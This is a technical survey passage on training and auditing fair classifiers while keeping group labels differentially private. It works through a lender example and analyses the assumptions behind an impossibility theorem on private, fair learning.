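A lender already holds its customers' incomes and repayment histories and may use them to decide applications. But the law may forbid the lender to collect the group label, which a regulator or the applicants themselves may hold instead. Jagielski and colleagues therefore argue that a fair learning algorithm often needs to hide only this label. They call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in one person's group. The resulting privacy guarantee is weaker than the whole-record privacy that Xue and Yu or Say and colleagues aim for, but it needs less noise because the algorithm can use features and outcomes unaltered.

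### Why encryption is not enough

Jagielski and colleagues responded to proposals to use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without sharing it with one another. A lender would contribute its loan records, a regulator would contribute race data, and the lender would receive only the finished model.

The technique hides the inputs but does not limit what the model reveals. A support vector machine that uses race as a feature would still expose the race of the borrowers whose records it stores, even if race were unrelated to everything else in the data. Differential privacy for the group label prevents this.

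Fairness figures can leak labels too. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers developers who never see the labels but can ask a compliance team how fair a model is. In the lender's original table, with 100 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1, the gap in approval rates is 0.18. Suppose a developer then submits a model that differs only in approving one more applicant. If the gap rises to 0.19, that applicant belongs to group 0, and if it falls to 0.16, the applicant belongs to group 1. When one group is small, developers can recover everyone's label with far fewer queries than there are people. Hamman and colleagues propose adding differentially private noise to the answers, in an amount that depends on the dataset and is usually smaller than the worst case would require.

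Neither label privacy nor whole-record privacy stops the lender from guessing a customer's group from a postcode. Label privacy also leaves the rest of the record unprotected, so the model could still reveal that a particular borrower defaulted. A lender worried about that needs to protect whole records.

### Adding noise to the counts

Jagielski and colleagues' simpler algorithm is a private version of a post-processing method by Hardt and colleagues. It has four steps:

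1. Train a model on features and outcomes, without the group label.
2. Count the people with each combination of group, outcome and model decision. Two groups give eight counts.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count. Changing one person's group lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2.
4. Use the noisy counts to choose, for each group, the probability of approving the people whom the model approved and the probability of approving those it refused. A linear program finds the probabilities with the fewest errors that keep the equalized odds gap within a limit.

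The lender's table shows how the linear program works without noise. Both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80, but the false positive rate is 0.20 in group 0 and 0.10 in group 1. The best solution with a gap of zero leaves the decisions for group 0 unchanged. In group 1, the lender approves 97% of the people the model approved and 11% of those it refused. On average, it still approves 16 of the group's 20 repayers, but it approves six of the 30 defaulters instead of three. Accuracy falls from 82% to 80%.

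The noisy version satisfies pure differential privacy for the group label, so a positive δ can't be what exempts it from Agarwal's theorem. Its fairness guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − β, because Laplace noise is occasionally very large. Let K be the number of groups, m the number of records, n the smallest number of people who share a group and an outcome, and L = ln(4K/β). Then, with that probability,

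error ≤ error of the non-private version + 24KL/(mε)

gap ≤ γ + 8L/(nε − 4L)

provided that nε is greater than 4L. Both limits apply to the training records.

For two groups and β = 0.05, 4L is 20.3. The lender's smallest cell is the 20 repayers in group 1, which is slightly too few for the theorem to apply at ε = 1. With 15,000 borrowers in the same proportions, the smallest cell has 2,000 people. At ε = 1, the theorem then guarantees a gap of at most γ + 0.02 and an increase in error of at most 0.016. At ε = 0.1, these bounds are γ + 0.23 and 0.16.

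The noise typically changes the measured gaps by only about 0.001 at ε = 1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.1. The guarantee is much looser than this, partly because it covers unlikely draws of the noise and partly because the linear program allows a larger gap than γ. At ε = 0.1, the program adds about 0.10 to the limit on the gap in true positive rates so that the noise doesn't rule out the best non-private solution. A lender that cares more about fairness could remove this allowance. The program would still have a solution, since constant classifiers have a gap of zero under any noisy counts, but the accuracy guarantee would no longer apply.

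The method has two drawbacks even without privacy. It may miss the most accurate fair classifier, because it can only adjust a model trained without regard to fairness. It also needs every new applicant's group label. If only a regulator holds that label, each loan decision would require an encrypted computation, which would probably be impractical.

### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

Jagielski and colleagues' other algorithm searches directly for the best fair classifier, which doesn't need the group label to make decisions. The algorithm treats training as a game. In each round, an Auditor measures the gaps between groups and puts more weight on the constraints that the classifiers have violated most. A Learner responds with the classifier with the lowest sum of error and weighted violations. The final classifier makes each decision using a classifier chosen at random from those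 rounds.

The Auditor adds Laplace noise to the gaps and the Learner chooses with the exponential mechanism, so each move satisfies pure differential privacy. The algorithm as a whole has δ > 0 because its privacy accounting allows a small δ to reduce the noise. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁷, each of the 20,000 moves can use about ε/1,600. The algorithm could also satisfy pure privacy, but if the moves' privacy losses are simply added up, each move could use only ε/20,000, which would require much more noise.

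With probability at least 1 − β, the final classifier satisfies

error ≤ error of the best γ-fair classifier + 2ν

gap ≤ γ + (1 + 2ν)/B

again on the training records. Apart from logarithmic factors, ν is of order

(B/s) · √(Kd/(mε))

where s is the smallest cell's share of the data and d measures how flexible the class of classifiers is.

B is the largest total weight that the Auditor can place on the constraints. If B is small, the Learner may accept an unfair classifier because the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Even with ν = 0, limiting the excess gap to 0.05 requires B = 20. But a larger B makes the Learner's scores more sensitive to each person's label, so the exponential mechanism chooses less accurately. With 2,000 people in the smallest cell, one changed label can alter a score by up to 0.04 when B = 20, compared with 0.005 when B = 2.

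A non-private version of the game can use a large B and run longer. With privacy, more rounds mean more noise in each round, so extra computing time can't remove the trade-off. The guarantee therefore needs a lot of data. For the lender's 15,000 borrowers, with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷ and B = 20, the limit on the error is far above 1 even for a very simple class of classifiers, so it guarantees nothing.

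The size of the smallest cell matters more here than in the simpler algorithm. If its share of the data halves, the lender needs about four times as many records to keep the same ν, whereas the simpler algorithm needs about twice as many to keep the same limit on the gap. As written, the game also sets its noise from the actual size of that cell, which depends on the labels the algorithm is supposed to protect, so the amount of noise can reveal something about them. Setting the noise from a lower limit on the cell size, fixed publicly in advance, would avoid this.

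### Why the group label helps at decision time

The trade-off eases if classifiers can use the group label and the lender only needs equal false positive rates. Jagielski and colleagues also assume that the Learner can choose classifiers that decide solely by group, such as "approve everyone in group 1 and nobody else". They call these classifiers maximally discriminatory, but the Learner can use them to repair a fairness violation.

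Suppose group 1's false positive rate is 0.10 below group 0's. Applying the rule "approve everyone in group 1" to about 9% of decisions closes the gap and adds at most 0.09 to the error. With two groups, removing a gap never raises the error by more than the size of the gap. The Learner therefore can't gain from unfairness once the weight is slightly above 1, so B = 2 suffices and the guaranteed bound on the gap becomes γ + 2ν.

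A classifier that can't see the group label may have no repair that adds so little error. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that can only refuse everyone, approve applicants with a certain feature, or mix the two rules at random. Suppose the allowed gap γ is 0.01. If the feature rule has a gap of 0.0100, the lender can use it all the time. If one changed label raises the gap to 0.0101, the lender can use it only 99% of the time. Changing one label can therefore change the best achievable error by order 1/(γm), compared with 1/m if the lender can also decide by group. A private algorithm has to hide this larger change. The result is about calculating the best error rate, so it is only indirect evidence that learning a good classifier without the label must sacrifice more accuracy.

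Jagielski and colleagues tested both algorithms on about 2,000 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The simpler algorithm achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at values of ε small enough to offer real protection. The game-based algorithm needed values too large for that, although the researchers calculate that ten times as many records would give the same results with an ε one tenth as large. Each record describes a whole community, so the test shows how the algorithms behave on a dataset of this size but does not involve any individual's private label.

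### Labels randomized before collection

Both algorithms require someone to hold the true labels. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, remove this requirement. Each person randomizes their own label before handing it over, a technique called randomized response. With K groups, people report their true group with probability

π = e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

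and each other group with probability π̄ = 1/(K − 1 + e^ε). This gives pure differential privacy for the label, even against the lender.

A classifier that doesn't use the reported labels is exactly fair to the reported groups if and only if it is exactly fair to the true ones. If it is only approximately fair, the gap between the reported groups is smaller than the gap between the true ones, because each reported group mixes members of the true groups. Suppose ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, so that people report their true group 75% of the time. The table shows the expected results for the 7,000 defaulters among the lender's 15,000 borrowers.

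| | True defaulters | of whom approved | Reported defaulters | of whom approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 3,750 | 675 (18%) |
| Group 1 | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 3,250 | 425 (13.1%) |

The gap in false positive rates appears to be 0.049, about half the true value of 0.10. A lender that relied on the reported labels could declare the model fair at γ = 0.05.

Mozannar and colleagues recover the true rates by reversing the randomization. For two groups, let n₀ and n₁ be the reported numbers of defaulters and a₀ and a₁ the approvals among them. The estimate for group 0 is

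true rate = (πa₀ − π̄a₁) / (πn₀ − π̄n₁)

In the example, the numerator is 0.75 × 675 − 0.25 × 425 = 400 and the denominator is 0.75 × 3,750 − 0.25 × 3,250 = 2,000, which gives the correct rate of 20%. Swapping the subscripts gives 10% for group 1. With more groups, the same calculation requires inverting a matrix that has π on its diagonal and π̄ everywhere else.

The correction also magnifies the random errors in the reports. At ε = 1.1, randomization gives the estimated gap a standard error of about 0.015, and at ε = 0.1 about 0.18, which is larger than the gap itself. If a trusted regulator held the labels and added Laplace noise to the counts, the standard errors would be 0.001 and 0.010. Hiding the labels from everyone therefore makes the standard error for this lender about 16 times as large.

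Mozannar and colleagues' learning algorithm uses half of the data to train a classifier that is approximately fair to the reported groups. It then uses the other half, with corrected rates, to adjust the decisions for the true groups. The adjustment requires new applicants to report a randomized label too. With high probability, the population gap is below a limit that shrinks with the square root of the sample size and does not depend on how complex the model is. But the constants are so large that for the lender's 15,000 borrowers at ε = 1.1, the limit at 95% confidence is 31, although a gap can never exceed 1.

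In their experiment on the Adult census data, with gender as the group label, the adjustment reduced the gap at every privacy level they tried, but it also lowered accuracy. Without the adjustment, strict privacy had little effect on accuracy, but only because the randomized labels hid so much of the unfairness that the fairness constraint had no effect.

### Training neural networks

*Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020) applies label privacy to neural networks. Its algorithm adds a penalty for each group whose results differ from the population's and raises the penalty's weight after every pass through the data if the difference persists. Only these penalties involve the group label, so the algorithm clips and adds noise to the group part of the penalty and leaves the ordinary gradients for accuracy unclipped. The final network does not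 need the label.

The noise in each training step is inversely proportional to one less than the size of the smallest group in the batch. In the bank marketing data, 8% of customers are under 25 or over 60. A batch of 100 would contain about eight of them, so it would need seven times as much noise as a batch split evenly between two groups. The noise also grows with the maximum penalty weight, which has the same role as B in the Learner's game.

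Tran and colleagues prove limits on the error that noise and clipping add to each step, but not on the final network's fairness gap. For comparison, they extended Mozannar and colleagues' approach to other fairness criteria. Some of their results at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 appear below, with accuracy first and the fairness gap second.

| Data and criterion | No fairness or privacy | Randomized labels | Tran and colleagues |
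| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, two genders, demographic parity | 0.848 / 0.181 | 0.792 / 0.063 | 0.799 / 0.019 |
| Bank, two age groups, demographic parity | 0.800 / 0.299 | 0.784 / 0.131 | 0.793 / 0.126 |
| Bank, five age groups, demographic parity | 0.807 / 0.341 | 0.774 / 0.336 | 0.805 / 0.193 |
| Bank, five age groups, equalized odds | 0.807 / 0.271 | 0.800 / 0.400 | 0.823 / 0.297 |

Randomized labels did badly with five age groups because at ε = 1 people report their true group only 40% of the time, compared with 73% when there are two groups. The comparison with Tran and colleagues' method is somewhat unequal, since randomized labels also hide the data from whoever trains the model. Tran and colleagues write that their method consistently reduced unfairness with more than two groups, but its average gap in equalized odds was slightly larger than that of the network trained without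 any fairness requirement.

They also adapt the method to data in which only some people disclose their group. Their formula implies that having fewer labels increases the noise needed for privacy, although they suggest the opposite. If 40% of people disclose their group, the smallest group shrinks in proportion and the noise has to be 2.5 times as large.

Earlier methods also had no proof that training would converge when each step used only a small batch. Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022) address this in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*. A fairness gap depends on everyone's results together, so a batch generally gives a biased estimate of how to reduce it. They therefore penalize a measure of dependence between decisions and groups that they can rewrite as an average over individuals by introducing an additional matrix. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalized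 loss and the matrix to raise it, much as the Learner and the Auditor work against each other. They add Gaussian noise to both updates.

For demographic parity with two groups and two decisions, the measure equals

gap² × (product of the group shares) / (approval rate × refusal rate)

The lender's original gap of 0.18 gives a penalty of 0.029, while a gap of 0.05 would give only about 0.002. Because the penalty falls with the square of the gap, the lender has to weight it heavily to remove small gaps.

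The privacy proof assumes that every group makes up at least a share ρ of the data. The lender can fix ρ in advance, so the amount of noise need not depend on the actual labels. The convergence theorem states that the average squared gradient of the penalized loss is of order

√(p · ln(1/δ)) / (εm)

for a network with p parameters. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped making progress. It does not ensure that the network is accurate or that its gap is below any particular γ. The theorem also covers a version of the algorithm that protects whole records, although the experiments protect only the label.

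Lowy and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on four datasets, including Adult and credit card defaults, for ε from 0.5 to 9. Their method gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness at every privacy level. At equal accuracy, it improved the demographic parity gap by an average of 80% over Tran and colleagues' method. They also trained a network with 1.6 million parameters to sort photographs of faces into nine age groups, with race as the group label. The earlier methods were unstable and usually put every image in the same age group, while the new one produced usable results. But ε was between 10 and 100 in this experiment, and even ε = 10 allows one changed label to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 22,000.

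The methods differ in both their privacy and their fairness guarantees.

| Method | Privacy of the group label | Guarantee about the gap | Label needed for decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jagielski and colleagues, noisy counts | δ = 0 | Limit on the training records, with probability at least 1 − β | Yes |
| Jagielski and colleagues, Learner and Auditor | δ > 0 | Limit on the training records, with probability at least 1 − β | No |
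| Mozannar and colleagues | δ = 0 | Limit on the population, with high probability | Yes, randomized |
| Tran and colleagues | δ > 0 | None | No |
| Lowy and colleagues | δ > 0 | None | No |

### Measuring fairness at LinkedIn

According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), LinkedIn applies label privacy when it checks its ranking models for racial disparities. The system measures fairness but doesn't train fairer models. One team holds the race data and another holds the models' results. They exchange encrypted records, and the system decrypts only the overall figures for each group.

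About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. Mozannar and colleagues show that such partial data can be used to measure equalized odds, provided that among people with the same group and outcome, those who disclose their group receive favourable decisions at the same rate as those who don't. LinkedIn did not consider its respondents representative. When it tried to correct for this statistically, it found the right direction of bias but could not reliably estimate the size. It therefore also uses surnames, locations and census tables to estimate the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial categories.

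The system applies randomized response to the survey answers with ε = 4.5, which leaves about 95% of them unchanged. Someone who belongs to a category can be 90 times as likely to be reported in it as someone who doesn't. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak protection by itself and also rely on encryption, prompt deletion and minimum group sizes. They say the randomization also protects respondents when LinkedIn repeats a measurement. But the system deletes the randomized answers after each run, and if it draws new noise the next time, the ε values add up, giving a combined ε of 9 after two runs.

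The measurements showed no statistically significant racial differences in two ranking systems. One measurement compared historically marginalized groups with everyone else, and the other compared all six categories.

Osoba and colleagues report that Meta's system for measuring fairness in ad delivery also combines surname and location estimates with differential privacy, but adds the noise to the aggregated results. They consider LinkedIn's approach stronger because it protects each answer before anyone combines the data. That protection covers only people who answered the survey. For other US members, LinkedIn infers race from surname and location, which label privacy does not prevent.

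## Which assumptions the impossibility theorem depends on

Algorithms that combine privacy, fairness and useful accuracy usually relax several assumptions of Agarwal's theorem at once. They may allow δ > 0, guarantee fairness only with high probability, and protect only the group label. Because these changes occur together, it helps to relax the assumptions one at a time to see which ones matter. Agarwal suggests two relaxations, high-probability fairness and restricted distributions, but analyses neither. Where no source is cited, the calculations below follow directly from the definitions, not from a published analysis.

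### Certain fairness

Agarwal's proof changes records in the lender's data until the classifier is unfair on the resulting dataset. The number of records that must change, k, measures how far the classifier is from unfairness.

In a table of 15,000 past borrowers with the same proportions as the lender's original table, the model has a true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups. If the lender applies equal opportunity with γ = 0.05, the way to break that limit with the fewest changes is to move refused repayers from group 1 to group 0. Moving 91 of them raises group 1's rate to 1,600/1,909, or 0.838, and lowers group 0's to 4,800/6,091, or 0.788. The gap is then just over 0.05, so k = 91.

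If a purely private algorithm outputs this model with probability q on the lender's data, it must output it on the unfair dataset with probability at least

q · e^(−εk)

This is a floor on the failure probability β. For ε = 1 and k = 91, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ times q. With about 82,500 borrowers, k would be 500 and the floor would be about 10⁻²¹⁷. Because the floor is above zero, a lender that insists on β = 0 has to give up the model.

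A lender that tolerates a tiny probability β of releasing an unfair model can still use an accurate one. Suppose the lender fixes the model in advance and counts how many records in the data would have to change to make the model unfair, with a count of zero if it is already unfair. The lender adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this count and releases the model only if the result exceeds 45. Otherwise it approves everyone. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so the rule satisfies pure differential privacy. At ε = 1, the lender releases the model on an unfair dataset with probability at most ½e^(−45), or 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰. On its actual data, it withholds the model with probability ½e^(−46), so it almost always gets 82% accuracy instead of the 53% it would get by approving everyone.

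The floor becomes a practical problem when εk is small. At ε = 0.01, it is 0.40q for the 15,000 borrowers, so an algorithm that usually outputs the model on the lender's data must often output that model on the unfair dataset too. With only the original 150 borrowers, moving one refused repayer opens a gap of 0.055, so k = 1 and the floor at ε = 1 is 0.37q. Sanyal and colleagues objected that the theorem does not show how unfairness grows as privacy becomes stricter. The floor shows this for the failure probability, but not for the average gap.

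It also shows why β > 0 is not enough if the lender insists on exact fairness. With γ = 0, changing one defaulter's record to that of a refused repayer breaks the equality, however many records there are, so k stays at 1 and the floor stays at e^(−ε) times q. Fioretto and colleagues explain the impossibility this way in their survey, where they note that a classifier cannot be perfectly fair on both a dataset and its neighbour. They add that the exponential mechanism can achieve relaxed fairness under pure differential privacy. Since Agarwal's theorem covers relaxed fairness too, the mechanism must also rely on its small chance of choosing an unfair classifier. A positive γ makes k large, which lowers the floor, and a positive β allows the small chance of unfairness that remains.

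### Pure privacy

Now suppose the lender insists on β = 0 but accepts δ > 0. A classifier with probability zero on one dataset can then have a probability as high as δ on a neighbouring dataset and δ(1 + e^ε) two records away. After k steps the limit is

δ(e^(εk) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.70 at 14 records and exceeds 1 at 15. At 15 or more records, the ban on releasing an unfair classifier therefore no longer restricts what the algorithm can do on the lender's data.

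The lender can exploit this with a variant of propose-test-release. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) introduced that method for statistics that are usually stable but can change a great deal on unusual data. To publish an interquartile range, for example, the algorithm computes how many data points would have to change to alter the range substantially, adds Laplace noise to that number, and publishes an estimate only if the noisy number is large enough.

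Laplace noise has no upper limit, so the test can occasionally pass when it shouldn't. A more recent version in *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (2025) lets the test accept bad data with probability at most δ. If the test is for fairness, however, accepting bad data means releasing an unfair model, so the lender needs noise with an upper limit.

Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy*, describe such noise. Their truncated Laplace distribution has the usual shape between −A and A and is zero outside that range, where

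A = (Δ/ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/(2δ))

and Δ is the sensitivity. Changing one record can shift the noisy answer by up to Δ. Most answers remain possible after the shift, and their probabilities change by at most a factor of e^ε. Answers within Δ of one end of the range can become impossible, but they have a total probability of only δ. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) explains in the same way why truncated noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy. As δ approaches zero, A grows without limit and the distribution becomes the ordinary Laplace distribution.

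For a sensitivity of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise never exceeds 13.7 records. A simpler formula, ln(4/δ)/ε, from *Differentially Private Medians and Interior Points for Non-Pathological Data* (2023), gives a slightly looser limit of 15.2.

The lender adds this noise to the model's distance from unfairness and releases the model only if the result exceeds 13.7. If the model is unfair on the data, the distance is zero and the result cannot exceed 13.7, so the lender never releases it. If the distance is at least 28, even the most negative noise leaves the result above 13.7, so the lender always releases it. The lender's model has a distance of 91, well above 28. If the lender doesn't release the model, it uses a constant classifier, which is also fair, so every possible output is fair on the training records.

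The table compares the probability of releasing the model at ε = 1 under this rule and under a second rule that uses ordinary Laplace noise and a threshold of 13.1. The second rule gives pure privacy with β = 10⁻⁶.

| Records from unfairness | Ordinary noise (δ = 0, β = 10⁻⁶) | Bounded noise (δ = 10⁻⁶, β = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (already unfair) | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
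| 14 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.9991 |
| 28 | 0.9999998 | 1 |

The two rules behave almost identically. The lender loses about the same amount of accuracy whether it accepts a one-in-a-million exception to its fairness guarantee or to its privacy guarantee.

There are other ways to build such a rule. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) uses noise that is always negative and peaks at −14.8 for the same ε and δ. The noisy distance is then always below the true one, so the lender could release the model whenever the noisy distance is positive. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* studies a similar rule, which publishes a category of data with a probability that depends on how many users belong to it.

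The lender can train a model with any private method and then apply the test, instead of choosing the model in advance. The ε and δ values of the two steps then add up. An unfair model never passes the test, however unfair it is. The distance is easy to calculate for equal opportunity, because it depends mainly on how many repayers in each group the model approves and refuses.

Stricter privacy requires more data. At ε = 0.1, the noise can reach 109 records, and the lender would release its model only about 9% of the time. With 150,000 borrowers, the distance would be 909, and the lender would always release the model. With γ = 0, no amount of data helps much, because an unfair dataset is always one record away. The lender can then release any particular non-constant model with probability at most δ.

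### The whole population as the database

The bounded-noise rule guarantees sample fairness. In Agarwal's setting the database is the whole distribution, so the same rule would guarantee population fairness. The lender would measure distance in steps of size σ, the largest difference between neighbouring distributions. But a real lender has only a sample, so it can't be certain of population fairness even if it ignores privacy.

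To see why, suppose an algorithm without privacy protection sometimes outputs a non-constant classifier h when given the lender's 150 records. As in Agarwal's proof, h must refuse some kind of applicant in one group and approve some kind in the other. Suppose also that 99% of the population belongs to these two kinds, split equally between the groups, with half of each group repaying, and that the other 1% has the same mix of records as the lender's sample. The true positive rates of h for the two groups then differ by at least 0.96.

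The lender could still have drawn its sample from this population. The chance of drawing exactly those 150 records is tiny, but at least 10⁻⁶²⁷. On that sample the algorithm sometimes outputs h, so it can't guarantee fairness on every population. The same argument rules out every non-constant classifier without assuming privacy.

Agarwal's theorem also holds for finite training sets, but that version needs the privacy condition only if fairness means sample fairness. In that case, a non-private algorithm could look for an accurate classifier that is fair on its training records. If fairness means population fairness, the privacy condition is redundant, because requiring fairness with certainty already rules out all classifiers except constant ones.

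Privacy matters again when the algorithm has full access to the distribution, because a non-private algorithm can then compute any classifier's fairness gap exactly and discard the unfair ones.

A lender that wants population fairness must therefore accept some β > 0 whether or not it protects its data. For the 15,000 borrowers, suppose the model's true positive rate in the population were 0.80 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1. In about 3 out of a million samples of this size, group 1's rate would be at least as high as group 0's. That probability is far larger than the minimum failure probability that pure privacy requires at ε = 1, which is 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. At ε = 0.1, the minimum is about 1 in 9,000, so privacy becomes the larger concern.

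### Every possible population

The theorem also requires fairness on every distribution, including ones no lender would encounter. Suppose the lender instead guarantees fairness only on a permitted set of distributions, while the algorithm stays purely private on all distributions. By the reasoning in Agarwal's proof, the algorithm can then use only classifiers that are fair on every distribution in the permitted set. If that set is small enough, some useful classifiers may meet this requirement.

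For example, suppose the lender knows from public data that between 78% and 82% of repayers in each group have savings, and that at most 20% of defaulters do. The rule "approve applicants with savings" then has a gap in true positive rates of at most 0.04. If half of all applicants repay, its accuracy is at least 79%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. A lender that always used this rule would satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 0, and its gap would never exceed γ = 0.05. It could also learn from its records by using the exponential mechanism to choose between several such rules.

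A restriction on the permitted populations helps only if it limits how the features that h relies on differ between the groups. Suppose the lender permits only populations in which each group makes up at least 30% of applicants and repays at a rate between 30% and 70%. This still allows a population with two groups of equal size, each repaying at a rate of 50%, in which h refuses everyone in group 0 and approves everyone in group 1, so the gap is 1.

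The restriction on populations may also have to be very tight. Suppose the lender allows every population within a certain total variation distance of its 15,000 records. Its model has a gap of at most 0.05 on all of them only if that distance is at most about 0.006. At a distance of 0.01, some allowed populations have a gap of 0.084.

The theorem can also be avoided if the privacy guarantee, too, covers only the permitted set, because the chain in Agarwal's proof then has to stay inside that set. If the set consists of separate clusters more than σ apart, the chain cannot cross between them, and the algorithm can use a different classifier in each. But people would have no privacy protection when the data fell outside the set, and the choice of classifier would reveal which cluster the data came from.

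Restricting the distributions also makes the fairness guarantee depend on the lender being right about the population. If the lender is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies and the algorithm does not detect the error. The release rules avoid this problem. The bounded-noise rule, for example, tests the model on the actual records and uses a constant classifier instead if the model is too close to being unfair on them.

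### Which published explanation fits

Agarwal and *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* both identify δ > 0 as the difference between the theorem and the algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues. The bounded-noise rule confirms that δ > 0 can be enough to avoid the impossibility, but Jagielski and colleagues' algorithm that adds noise to counts works with δ = 0. Both of their algorithms allow a positive β, which is enough by itself.

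Say and colleagues point to another difference, that Jagielski and colleagues protect only the group label. This weakens the theorem, because a chain of neighbouring datasets can then change people's groups but not their features or outcomes. But part of the obstacle remains. Suppose δ = 0 and β = 0, and a classifier that ignores the group label approves some repayers in the training data and refuses others. Assigning every approved repayer to group 1 and every refused repayer to group 0 would produce a gap of 1. The algorithm can therefore output only classifiers that treat all repayers in the data alike. Such a classifier could still refuse defaulters whose features no repayer shares, so some useful accuracy may be possible under equal opportunity. Under demographic parity, the same argument requires the classifier to give everyone in the training data the same answer.

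Sanyal and colleagues come closest to identifying the right assumptions when they write that the proof relies heavily on both pure privacy and an algorithm that is always fair. They don't make clear that relaxing either condition is enough to avoid the impossibility when γ is positive and there are enough records. Their lower bound for approximate privacy also can't be a stronger version of Agarwal's theorem, because the bounded-noise rule shows that the theorem is false for δ > 0, even when δ = 10⁻⁶.

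Say and colleagues call the assumptions behind such impossibility results unrealistic. They cite both Cummings and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues but do not say which assumptions they mean, although the two papers make very different ones. Say and colleagues' own guarantee allows δ > 0 and limits only the average gap, so its success doesn't show which of these two relaxations is needed either. They present the guarantee as holding for any distribution, which suggests that restricting the population is not essential.

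The theorem's least realistic assumption is that fairness must be certain. No lender with a finite sample can be certain that a non-constant classifier is fair on every possible population. Pure privacy is a much more ordinary requirement, since the Laplace and exponential mechanisms both satisfy it. The published algorithms therefore probably succeed because they allow a small fairness gap and a small chance of exceeding it. A positive δ could replace that chance, but most of the algorithms do not need one to avoid the impossibility result.

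Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, gives a different account of the conflict. Fairness requires accurate statistics for each group, and privacy noise makes the statistics for small groups less reliable. Watson derives a minimum number of records of order

d/(ε²pF²)

for d features, a minority share p and a permitted gap F, and calls the goals infeasible below it. The formula multiplies the separate requirements for accuracy and fairness, although satisfying the larger of the two would be enough. More importantly, a shortage of this kind disappears as the lender collects more records. Agarwal's theorem applies even to an algorithm that knows the whole population exactly, so noise in estimating group statistics can't be its cause.

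## Whether group size and the fairness measure explain the opposing theorems

Sanyal and colleagues prove that accurate private algorithms fail rare subgroups however large the dataset becomes, while Xue and Yu, as well as Say and colleagues, prove that the unfairness added by privacy vanishes as the data grow. These theorems are compatible because they measure fairness differently and make different assumptions about which groups grow with the dataset. A larger dataset relieves a group's shortage of records only if it includes more records from that group.

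### Fixed shares and fixed counts

Xue and Yu assume that every group's share of the population stays above some constant, and the constants in the bound by Say and colleagues depend on the smaller group's share. A lender that collects ten times as many records therefore gets about ten times as many from each group. In the long-tail model, the number of rare subgroups grows with the number of records, so each subgroup still has the same small number of records on average.

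At δ = 0.00001, the noise that Xue and Yu add to the measured gap in approval rates has a standard deviation of 9.7/(n_min · ε), where n_min is the number of records from the smaller group in the half of the data used for the measurement. At ε = 1, it comes to about 0.002 if the smaller group has 5,000 records and 0.10 if it has 100, which is twice a permitted gap of 0.05. (Their privacy proof needs the repair described earlier, but the repaired method's error also shrinks in proportion to 1/n_min.)

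The table applies the formula to 10% of the population, first as a single group and then divided into many types of applicant with ten records each.

| Records used for the measurement | Records in the single group | Noise for the single group | Number of rare types | Noise for each rare type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.097 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0097 | 100 | 0.97 |
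| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.00097 | 1,000 | 0.97 |

Small groups also have larger sampling errors. An approval rate near 50% measured on n records has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the privacy noise exceeds the sampling error when n is below about 375/ε². That is 375 records at ε = 1 and about 37,600 at ε = 0.1.

A real lender has one dataset of fixed size, so neither limit describes it exactly. Whether its model can be both private and fair depends on how many records each group has and how small ε is.

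### Equal approval rates with unequal errors

Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because Sanyal and colleagues merge all the rare subgroups into a single minority when they measure unfairness. In their example, 20,000 of the 100,000 records belong to that minority. If the lender used half of the data to measure approval rates, the noise would be only about 0.001. The lender could then easily enforce demographic parity between rare and common types of applicant, but still be unable to tell which rare types repay.

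Suppose half of the applicants in each category repay, and a private model always predicts correctly for common types but can only guess with even odds for rare ones.

| | Common types | Rare types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 50% |
| Error rate | 0% | 50% |

The demographic parity gap is zero, while the accuracy discrepancy is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. This model satisfies the kind of guarantee that Say and colleagues prove, which holds no matter how inaccurate the underlying model is. Sanyal and colleagues' results do not carry over to demographic parity, although they expect them to carry over to related fairness measures.

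The model in the table has an equal opportunity gap of 0.50. The lender can close this gap by approving every applicant of a rare type, which raises that type's true positive rate to 100%. The model is still wrong about half of these applicants, and its overall accuracy stays at 90%.

Equalized odds is much harder to satisfy because coin tosses approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate, whatever the coin's bias. To match both rates, the lender would have to make its decisions about common types just as uninformative, which would reduce its accuracy to 50%, the trivial level.

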